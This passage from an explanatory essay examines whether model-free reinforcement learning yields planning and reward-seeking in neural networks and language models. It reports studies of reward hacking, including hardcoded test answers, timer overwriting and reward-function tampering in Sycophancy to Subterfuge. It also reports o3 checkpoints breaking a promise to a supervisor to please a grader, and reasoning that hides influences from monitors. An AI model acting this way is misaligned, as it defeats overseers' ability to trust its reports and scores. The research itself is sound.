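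Wang and colleagues propose this as a theory of the brain, in which the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex by a model-free rule and the prefrontal cortex becomes a learning system in its own right. The idea is also relevant to language models, because their parameters are also usually fixed during use, and they adapt to a conversation only through the text in their context. If the interpretation is right, a model-free training rule can produce a system that does model-based learning after training.

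### The habit objection

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown that a subject can produce the model-based pattern without predicting the consequences of any action. One way is to treat the result of the last trial as a cue:

| What happened on the last trial | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | Choose A |
| No reward in *a* | Choose B |
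| Reward in *b* | Choose B |
| No reward in *b* | Choose A |

An ordinary model-free learner can acquire this table by trial and error if it remembers where the last trial ended. After choosing A and finding a reward in *b*, it then switches to B, as a planner would. It does this out of habit, because choosing B after a reward in *b* has tended to be rewarded, without representing that B leads to *b*.

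The table depends only on the previous trial, while a planner that gradually updates its estimates is influenced by several earlier trials. Wang and colleagues' network was also influenced by several trials, so it wasn't just following this table. But Akam and colleagues describe a more elaborate habit that is much harder to detect. It uses all the rewards so far to estimate which state is currently the good one, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A when *a* is good and B when *b* is good. In their simulations, this strategy earned about as much reward as planning did and looked very similar in the standard analyses. They could still tell the two apart by fitting both strategies to the full record of choices.

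This weakens the case that Wang and colleagues' network plans. The model-based algorithm they compared it with also kept a running estimate of which state was good, so we would expect the elaborate habit to produce closely matching prediction errors too. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several strategies to their choices. Planning and the elaborate habit fitted best overall, but only the habit matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the match improved with more training. This is a conference abstract about other networks, so it doesn't settle what the original network was doing, but it does make the habit the more likely explanation.

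One remedy is to change the transitions as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which A sometimes switches to leading mostly to *b*, and B mostly to *a*. The rule "choose A after a reward in *a*" is then wrong about as often as it is right, while a planner only has to update its model. But a network with enough practice at these reversals could estimate two hidden facts (which state is good and which action usually leads there) and store a response to each of the four combinations.

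Memorisation becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of situations grows. There are 635,376 ways to place four boxes on 64 empty squares, before counting the walls, the targets and the player, and the DRC solves levels it has never seen. It could still have learned general rules of thumb, so the experiments that edited its plans are important evidence that it uses them. Wang and colleagues showed that behaviour can look model-based after model-free training, and the Sokoban studies went further by finding plans inside the network.

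### Rhymes in language models

A language model does one *forward pass* for each token, computing the probabilities of the next token from the text so far. The best-known evidence of planning within forward passes comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In a version of their example described in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model has to write the second. It could choose each word as it comes and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose a rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

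This is something like a plan with two candidates. But a representation of "rabbit" could be active early without affecting anything, so later work has tried to be stricter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network that causally control the coming rhyme from places that only contain information about it. A place counts as causal only if replacing its activity with activity from a run with a different rhyme changes the output to that rhyme.

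*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the network represents the rhyme ahead of time. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose words that lead up to the rhyme. For example, a writer who plans to end a line with "rabbit" has a reason to mention hunger or fur earlier in the line. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to Claude.

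Some language models seem to pick a rhyme early but do little to prepare for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on rhyming couplets by changing the models' internal representation of the rhyme. In the larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme they produced, which is evidence of forward planning. The researchers then took the words that a model had written on the way to the new rhyme and gave them to the same model without the change. If those words had been chosen to prepare for the new rhyme, they should have steered the model towards it, but the model went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully in the first place.

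How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation done before the first output token contains about later tokens. On text generated from a formal grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, the computation contained much more information about distant tokens. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the network used the information to choose its path.

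### What carries over from Sokoban

The Sokoban results show that model-free training doesn't rule out planning, but they don't show that fine-tuned language models plan. The two cases might differ because the DRC trained on a single game with fixed rules for hundreds of millions of steps, and it could see the whole board. Its passes also let it keep working on the same plan before and between moves. Most language models run a fixed number of layers for each token. When a problem takes more computation than that, they usually write out their reasoning, which is a separate form of planning with its own evidence.

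The rhyme results are also evidence of a narrower kind of planning than the DRC results. When the DRC plans a push, it represents where the box will go, which depends on the rules of the game, whereas a language model planning a rhyme represents a word that it will write itself. This requires no environment model beyond the trivial one that adds a token to the text. The couplet experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a coding assistant predicts what a command will do and chooses accordingly. Testing this would take an experiment like Bush and colleagues', but with edits to the assistant's internal prediction instead of to a planned route.

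It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning contributed to the planning of rhymes, since pretraining could easily have produced it. When a network trains on a couplet, the error in predicting the last word is used to adjust all the earlier computations that fed into the prediction, including those at the end of the first line. The network can therefore learn to prepare for a rhyme without any reward. *Internal Planning in Language Models* supports this possibility because its networks learned to find paths from prediction losses alone, although no causal test has confirmed the role of their early computation.

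Reinforcement learning could still strengthen such planning. Rewarding the finished response reinforces any early computation that makes a good ending more likely, and the Sokoban network shows that a network can learn to plan through this kind of training alone. A language model would start from whatever it had learned in pretraining. To separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, researchers would have to make the same internal changes in a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, and see whether the changes have more effect after fine-tuning. Finding a planned rhyme in a finished chat model can't separate them, because that model has been through both kinds of training.

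## Planning in the written chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, often looks like planning. The model lists options, predicts the outcome of each and picks one. But we can't tell from the text alone whether the predictions affected the choice.

### Reasoning tokens as actions and as computation

In the token-by-token description, every token is an action, and GRPO trains reasoning tokens the same way as the final answer. But only the answer, or the command that the network runs, affects the user. For the user's task, the reasoning is computation that happens before the action.

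When a network writes "deleting this folder would break the website" and then leaves the folder alone, it has taken several actions if each token counts as an action, but none yet if only steps in the user's task count, such as deleting the folder. Both descriptions are correct. A model-free method can therefore train a network to choose good reasoning tokens, and those tokens can amount to planning about the user's task.

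Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, combine the two descriptions in what they call a thought MDP. Its state consists of an environment state and a thought state. An environment action can change the environment and produce a reward, while a thought action changes only the thought state and produces no reward. For a language model, the thought state is whatever text does not affect the grade.

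They prove that the best possible policy never thinks, because it could immediately take the action that the thinking leads to. Thinking is useful only to an imperfect policy that does better in some thought states than in others. For example, suppose each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less, and a network succeeds 50% of the time if it acts immediately and 80% of the time if it thinks once first. Thinking once is then worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, compared with 0.5 for acting immediately. If a second thought would raise the success rate only to 85%, the network should act after the first, since $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$ is less than 0.8.

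Hanna and Corrado also tested whether correct intermediate text helps real language models. They asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers, and every model did much better when the prompt included partial sums. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%. The researchers supplied the partial sums and left only the last addition to the model, so the experiment shows that correct intermediate text is useful but doesn't show that the models would have written it themselves.

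A thought in this model improves the policy's choice in the current state, as planning does, but it doesn't have to involve look-ahead. In another of their experiments, a small network moved around a grid and could also output the letters A and B, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, A had preceded walks to the lower right corner and B walks to the upper left. The researchers then trained the network with REINFORCE, rewarding it for visiting both corners in that order. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. The letters controlled where the network went without predicting anything, so evidence that reasoning text affects an action isn't enough to show that a network is planning.

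### An agent that frees disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 GB on a server. The agent writes that deleting the folder of old backups would free 60 GB but destroy the only copy of last year's invoices. It also writes that clearing the package cache would free 25 GB, and that the server can download the packages again. Then it clears the cache. There are at least three ways to explain this:

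- **The predictions decided the choice.** The agent rejected the first command because of the predicted loss of the invoices.
- **The choice came first.** The agent was going to clear the cache anyway, perhaps because that is the usual advice online, and the text only justifies it.
- **Training rewarded text that looks like search.** Responses that compared two options tended to score well, so GRPO reinforced the pattern whether or not the comparison had contributed to the score.

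The second and third explanations can both be true of the same response. To test the first, a researcher can stop the agent before it states a decision, change the effects it predicted, and let it continue. In the changed version, there is a second copy of the invoices elsewhere, and clearing the cache would break an installation in progress.

| Change to the reasoning | If the predictions decided | If the choice came first | If only the look of search matters |
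|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the predicted effects | Deletes the backups | Clears the cache | Clears the cache |
| Reword them with the same meaning | Clears the cache | Clears the cache | Clears the cache |
| Remove the reasoning, over many tasks | Chooses worse | Chooses as before | May choose worse |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes the same general test, in which changing a step the model depends on should change the output in a predictable way. The rewording controls for the possibility that any interference disturbs the agent. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses such a control for reasoning tasks, along with a program that computes what the answer should be after each change. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tests agents by replacing one reasoning step with a contradictory one and rerunning everything that follows.

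If the agent cleared the cache in 96 of 100 runs with the original text, 94 with the reworded text and 15 with the reversed predictions, the predictions would clearly determine most of its choices. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the agent might clear the cache after recognizing that the new prediction is false, in which case it does take predictions into account.

### What outcome-based training did to DeepSeek-R1

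Outcome-based training usually doesn't score the quality of the reasoning, so it can reinforce all three kinds of text. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO from a pretrained network, without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right markers, but not on the content of the reasoning.

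Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that it associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the network learning to reconsider its work.

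Longer responses explain some of this. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and the paper attributes a jump in length and performance to this change. Longer responses have room for more reflective words, and the list of those words included "but" and "however", which are common in any long argument.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the pretrained network behind R1-Zero already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" when it solved maths problems. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with more self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. They also found that GRPO encourages long wrong answers, because it averages over the tokens of each response, so each token of a wrong answer is penalised less when the answer is longer. For example, if a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is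 0.0058 when the response has 100 tokens and 0.00058 when it has 1,000. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias, wrong responses stopped getting progressively longer.

The improvement in accuracy is real, and the longer reasoning probably caused some of it. But longer text with more self-correction isn't in itself evidence of an environment model. A language model can check a line of algebra, which may be a kind of search, without predicting how anything outside the text will respond.

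The released model, DeepSeek-R1, had further training that did reward properties of the reasoning text. A reward for writing in a single language made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A safety reward model scored the reasoning along with the answer. Rewards like these can make the reasoning look better without making it a more accurate account of how the network chose its answer.

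### Editing the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written steps constrain its answer. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model with 9 billion parameters, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after the edit |
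|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model relied on its text more when the questions were harder. Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics problems and wording in the others, but the kind of edit doesn't fully explain the difference. When they changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic problems from the hardest set, the model gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The same agent could therefore plan in writing when a choice is difficult and merely justify itself when the choice is easy.

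A model could give a wrong answer after an edit without evaluating the new information. Some edits confidently asserted a wrong answer and others ruled out the right one, so the model could have simply followed them. The disk-space test should therefore change the predicted effects and stop before the verdict.

The cases where the model recovered are also hard to interpret. The model might have noticed the mistake and corrected it, or it might have ignored the text. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify these cases, and the share labeled as ignoring the edit ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions. The figures for wrong answers didn't depend on this wording.

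Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found that errors carried through to its answers less often. They credit reinforcement learning with teaching it to check its work. But according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, so this model learned to check by imitation. Any effect of reinforcement learning was indirect, through the network that generated many of those samples.

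There is also evidence for the second explanation, that the choice came first. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The estimate often didn't match the point where the written reasoning reached the answer. In the most common mismatch, the model kept writing reasoning after it had settled. That later text can't have produced the answer, though the earlier text might have.

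### Useful traces with the wrong content

According to the third explanation, text resembling a search can help even if it does not describe a search of the actual problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes. A\*, a standard search algorithm, finds a path by repeatedly choosing a promising square and adding its neighbours to a list, with the length of the path to each one and an estimate of the remaining distance. The record of these steps is planning in written form, because the algorithm works out where each move would lead.

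The researchers trained small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One network saw only the mazes and the correct paths. Another also saw the A\* record for each maze before the path. A third saw a record from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the maze it had been given. A program then checked every step the trained networks wrote.

| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid records among solved mazes |
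|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | (none written) |
| Correct records, then paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Records of other mazes, then paths | 83.3% | 0% |

With a different type of maze, the network trained on irrelevant records did even better, solving 89.1% compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct records. The irrelevant records contained no information about the maze being solved, so the network must have found the path in some other way, perhaps using the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the records' consistency matters more than their correctness.

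This shows that text can look like search and improve results without containing a usable prediction. It doesn't show that the network trained on correct records ignored them, because two networks can learn to solve the same problem differently. Testing whether it did would require editing that network's record while it was working on a maze.

Further training with GRPO made the networks more accurate but didn't consistently make their records more valid. On the second type of maze, the network trained on correct records went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, while the share of valid records among its solved mazes fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first type, validity stayed at about 97% to 98%. One illegal step was enough to fail a record of several thousand tokens, so an invalid record could still have been mostly right.

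*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a similar gap in school-level maths problems. Among correct answers, the share with invalid reasoning was 0.5% for problems with 15 operations and 31.6% for problems with 23. The paper also questions an earlier argument that such networks plan. The networks calculated only the quantities they needed, which seemed to require working out in advance which ones mattered, but their training examples had also contained only the necessary quantities. When the researchers trained a network on examples with unnecessary calculations, only 40% of its solutions were free of such calculations, compared with 99.9% after the usual training.

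### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

An agent's reasoning can also omit something that affected its choice. For example, the agent might delete the old backups partly because the user mentioned in passing that they were annoying, but cite only the 60 GB. To look for such omissions, researchers add a hint to the prompt and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer directly while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions it.

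These omissions are common. Jia and Mu cite a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that when reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), faithfulness also depends on how the cue reaches the model, so a single percentage can't describe a model in general. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) warns against relying on the written reasoning when the influence is implicit.

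An agent that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning may still be planning. Its predictions could determine most of its choices, with the hint changing only those where the options are nearly equal. The hint experiments show that the written reasoning is incomplete. To find out whether the predictions affect the agent's choices, researchers would have to edit the predictions and see whether the choices change.

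Most of the percentages for edited or invalid reasoning come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the strongest systems. Those systems may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and editing a system's text won't reveal planning it does internally. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites research on networks that reason in their internal states, as well as press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a new architecture that some safety experts fear will make models harder to control.

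### When a trace shows use of an environment model

The disk-space agent uses an environment model in its written reasoning if it predicts what the server will do and its choice changes when the prediction changes. The network must also make the prediction itself. If researchers write every prediction, they learn whether the agent can act on predictions but not whether it can make them. They can test its ability to make them separately by changing the server. For instance, if the file listing includes a second copy of the invoices, the agent should stop predicting that the invoices will be lost.

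The habit objection to the two-step task also applies here. An agent could learn to avoid any command that its text links with phrases like "only copy", without considering what would be lost. A better test changes a number in the prediction and leaves the alarming words alone. If clearing the cache is now predicted to free only 15 GB, it no longer meets the user's request for 20 GB, and an agent that uses the prediction should look for more space elsewhere. If the agent responds correctly to many such changes, it is probably not just reacting to learned phrases.

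The predictions don't have to be accurate. If the agent keeps the backups because it wrongly believes they hold the only copy of the invoices, it is still planning, but with a poor environment model.

If the agent clears the cache no matter what outcome it predicts in its text, the written plan probably didn't determine its choice. The agent could still have predicted within its forward passes that the invoices would be lost.

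## The claim that policy-gradient training does not produce reward-seekers

A network that plans needs some standard for judging outcomes. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning usually does not make reward that standard, so even after extensive training on a score, a network usually does not try to get a high score. He later limited this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which is why people who disagree about language models often argue over whether they are model-free.

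### How the argument goes

Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot would qualify if it chose to leave trash on the floor for a reward rather than clean the floor for none. It wouldn't need an explicit idea of reward, because the definition covers only its choices.

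His first premise is that a high reward just makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In the policy-gradient formula, reward appears only in the advantage. The network usually doesn't receive the advantage as an input, and nothing in the formula makes a high advantage the network's goal.

The second premise is that early in training, the network is unlikely to be performing computations about reward that training could reinforce. Suppose a person rewards the robot whenever it puts trash in the can. At first, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training builds on those computations. If the room happens to be blue, nobody expects the robot to put trash away in order to make the walls blue, and Turner sees no better reason to expect early computations about reward.

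The third premise covers what happens once the robot understands that a button delivers its reward. By then it already cares about putting away trash. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button again and so put away less trash. Because that outcome is bad by its current values, it doesn't press the button. This requires the robot to foresee the effects of its own retraining, so Turner's argument about model-free training assumes that such training can produce a planner.

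Turner thinks that trained systems may care about reward a little, as people do, but that reward won't be their main goal.

He also answers two arguments for the opposite view. One is that training selects for systems that get reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that coincides with reward. Suppose a robot in a maze gets reward only for reaching the exit, which is the only red object. A robot that wants reward, one that wants the exit and one that wants red objects would all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who mainly want other things.

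The other argument comes from theorems showing that some reinforcement learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the learner to explore far more than any real system could. If the theorems applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one they had never tried.

In November 2022 Turner corrected his first premise, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He now says this isn't true in general. A policy-gradient step changes whichever parameters would make the rewarded action more likely, which needn't be the ones that produced it. So a step could strengthen a weak tendency to think about reward even if that tendency had little to do with the action.

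A note from September 2023 says the essay addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting, including PPO and REINFORCE. Language models trained with PPO fit that description. But the 2022 essay says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way Turner had not yet tried to analyse. This change is a problem for the second premise, because a robot with random parameters has no concept of reward, while a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

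### Branwen's objections

The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued in online discussions that the conclusion fails even for model-free methods, because a model-free training process can produce a network that does model-based learning internally.

His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives reward more often. He first imagines using REINFORCE to train a simple network that has no input. The network learns to pull the left lever. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one forever. Turner's description fits this network well, since it just repeats what training reinforced.

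Branwen then imagines training a recurrent network the same way, but with its past rewards as an input and with levers that swap from time to time. After training, its parameters no longer change, but when the levers swap, the network pulls the wrong one a few times and then switches. In his view, it has learned a statistical model of the levers, which it uses to get as much reward as it can.

We can calculate the switch point for a simple case. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 60% of the time and the bad one 40%, and the network starts with odds of 1 to 7 that the levers have just swapped. A failure is 1.5 times as likely if they have swapped (0.6 compared with 0.4), so each failure multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds are 5.06 to 7 after four failures in a row and 7.59 to 7 after five, so the network should switch after the fifth.

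The habit objection to the two-step task applies here too. Branwen himself points out that a very short program could replace the recurrent network by repeating the last action if recent rewards are high enough and switching otherwise. Such a program doesn't represent levers or swaps. There is also no task in this example apart from getting reward, so the example can't show what a system does when getting reward and doing the task require different actions. Turner's definition depends on that behavior.

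Branwen's general point is still right, and the Sokoban network is a better example of it, because researchers found plans inside the network. But a planner can plan for something other than reward, and the network's standard for choosing routes differed from the reward it was trained on. Evolution illustrates both points, since it is a blind process that produced creatures who plan, as Branwen says, and those creatures don't mainly want what it selected for, as Turner says.

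Branwen's other objection is that the essay applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, which includes neither people nor language models. He says that language models do optimise reward, and that this explains why they cheat on tests. If the class is defined by the update rule, he is wrong, because PPO and GRPO are the kind of method that the essay is about. His objection is stronger if the class is defined by what a system knows when training starts, because language models already know about reward and the essay's analysis does not cover such systems. This is true whether or not language models are called model-based.

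### Whether AlphaZero optimises reward

The two also disagreed about AlphaZero, even though it is clearly model-based and its reward is the result of the game. It searches ahead before each move and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops.

Turner denies that AlphaZero as a whole optimises reward. The neural network learned its evaluations from past rewards, so it may have learned to give high evaluations to something that used to go along with reward, such as capturing pieces. The search then looks for positions with high evaluations. Turner accepts that a system would be optimising reward if most of its optimisation came from searching directly on the reward, but he says AlphaZero doesn't work this way.

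Branwen replies that the search corrects the network. With enough search, AlphaZero reaches the ends of games, where it uses the actual result, and the network's errors no longer matter. He regards the network as a cache of earlier results that saves the search some work. As evidence, he mentions that programs of this type give up pieces or territory when ahead, if this makes the win safer, and take big risks when behind. One would expect this from a system that aims only to win, since a system that treated pieces as a goal in themselves would hold on to them.

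Suppose AlphaZero can either capture a rook or make a quiet move. Its network estimates a 70% chance of winning after the capture and 60% after the quiet move, but the capture lets the opponent force checkmate in four moves, while the quiet move wins. A search that stops after two moves picks the capture, and one that reaches the checkmate picks the quiet move. Turner describes the first kind of search and Branwen the second. Both occur in a real game, because early searches mostly stop at the network's estimates and late ones often reach the end of the game. Which description fits therefore changes during a game, and the label "model-based" doesn't determine it.

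Neither answer makes AlphaZero a reward-seeker in the sense that worries people. Its environment model contains the board and the rules but not the computer that records who won, so its search can't include changing that record, however deep it goes. But a coding assistant's environment can include the test suite that scores it.

### Turner's reply of December 2025

By 2025 language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. He replied that the term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward optimization. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal requirements of a task in an unintended way, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the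 function that computes it. Turner says that his essay was only about reward optimization, and that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

The distinction between specification gaming and reward tampering isn't always clear. One commenter mentioned a system that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. This is specification gaming if the timer is part of the task, but it looks like tampering if the timer is part of the reward function. Outcome-based training makes the distinction even less clear, because the test suite is both a file in the task and the grader.

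For evidence about tampering, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained Claude on a series of tasks meant to lead it gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude tampered with it in 8 of 33,000 trials. This gives his view some support, as he claims, because a system that mainly wanted reward should have tampered far more often if it noticed the opportunity and expected to get away with it.

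Turner also accepts that the evidence has a large gap, since nobody knows how to test reliably whether a system chooses its actions because it expects a high reward. Such a system might never tamper with its reward function, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Even a chain of thought that mentions reward has several possible explanations. The system might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AI systems talk in its training text. It might want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

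Turner withdrew one part of his argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become the main goal only if thoughts about reward occurred early in training, and that early systems wouldn't have the concept of reward. He now says he hadn't understood that language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts could occur and training could strengthen them.

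Suppose 1% of a network's early rollouts include reasoning about what the tests check, and that these pass 60% of the time, while the others pass 40%. If each round of training scales each kind of rollout's share in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of this reasoning rise by a factor of 1.5 per round, and after twelve rounds it appears in more than half of all rollouts. PPO and GRPO behave only roughly like this. If the reasoning had started at 0%, it would have stayed there, as in Turner's original picture. If both kinds of rollout had passed equally often, its share would have stayed at 1%, as his reply to the selection argument implies. So in language models, the growth of this reasoning depends on whether thinking about the grader gets more reward than thinking about the task, which it should wherever the grader can be fooled.

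Turner gives two other reasons why he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining data includes many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and networks trained on it may imitate that stereotype. It also now seems easy to make a language model pursue reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicts that reward optimization won't arise spontaneously, and he set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to demonstrate a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

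1. It reliably chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in a wide range of tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on demonstrations of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

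A second prediction, about the cause, would fail only if the first one failed and there was also evidence that stories about AI weren't responsible. Researchers could provide this evidence by replicating the result in a network that was never trained on text about AI, by removing the stereotype with a method already known to work, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

The third condition makes the first prediction quite safe. A system that always did whatever it thought would score best but never interfered with the scoring would not count, although Turner says in the same reply that such a system would be optimising reward.

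### Teaching a network opposite beliefs about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a test for the kind of motive that Turner had called untestable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor. This definition is broader than Turner's reward optimization because it doesn't require tampering or a preference for reward over the task, but it is narrower in one way because the model has to represent the grader.

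The simplest test for reward-seeking would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a case where the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But models often treat such hints as suspicious. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 concluded that the conflict between grader and user was a test, and followed the user.

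The researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it to predict the text of thousands of fake documents they had generated, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents might say that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. None of the documents described an AI system that followed the grader's preference, because the model could then have imitated that system.

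This alone didn't work. In early experiments, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and used them. A model that only wants to please users could similarly start using comprehensions after reading that the grader likes them, because it assumes that users do too. To prevent this, the researchers trained two copies of every model on conflicting preferences. The first copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and the second learned the reverse. The grader gap is

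$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses feature $f$, here comprehensions. In the first copy, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second copy they trade places. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. For most results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a style that already appears in 97% of programs can't become much more common.

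They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they made 36 fine-tuned models, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose during the run against all three other parties. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anybody's preferences.

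The rise was clear for every pairing on short Python tasks, but on a coding task that involved an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown.

In the honesty tests, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The researchers counted how often each copy broke the promise.

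| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds was about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it had also read that the leadership wanted the task finished, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

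### Whether the gap measures what it should

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known preferences. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified all three preferences. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users.

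A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat, compared with 2 and 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. This is consistent with Redwood's earlier observation that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more strongly than Kimi did. The fake documents never mentioned the specific tricks these models had learned, so training them to cheat had apparently also made them more responsive to graders in general.

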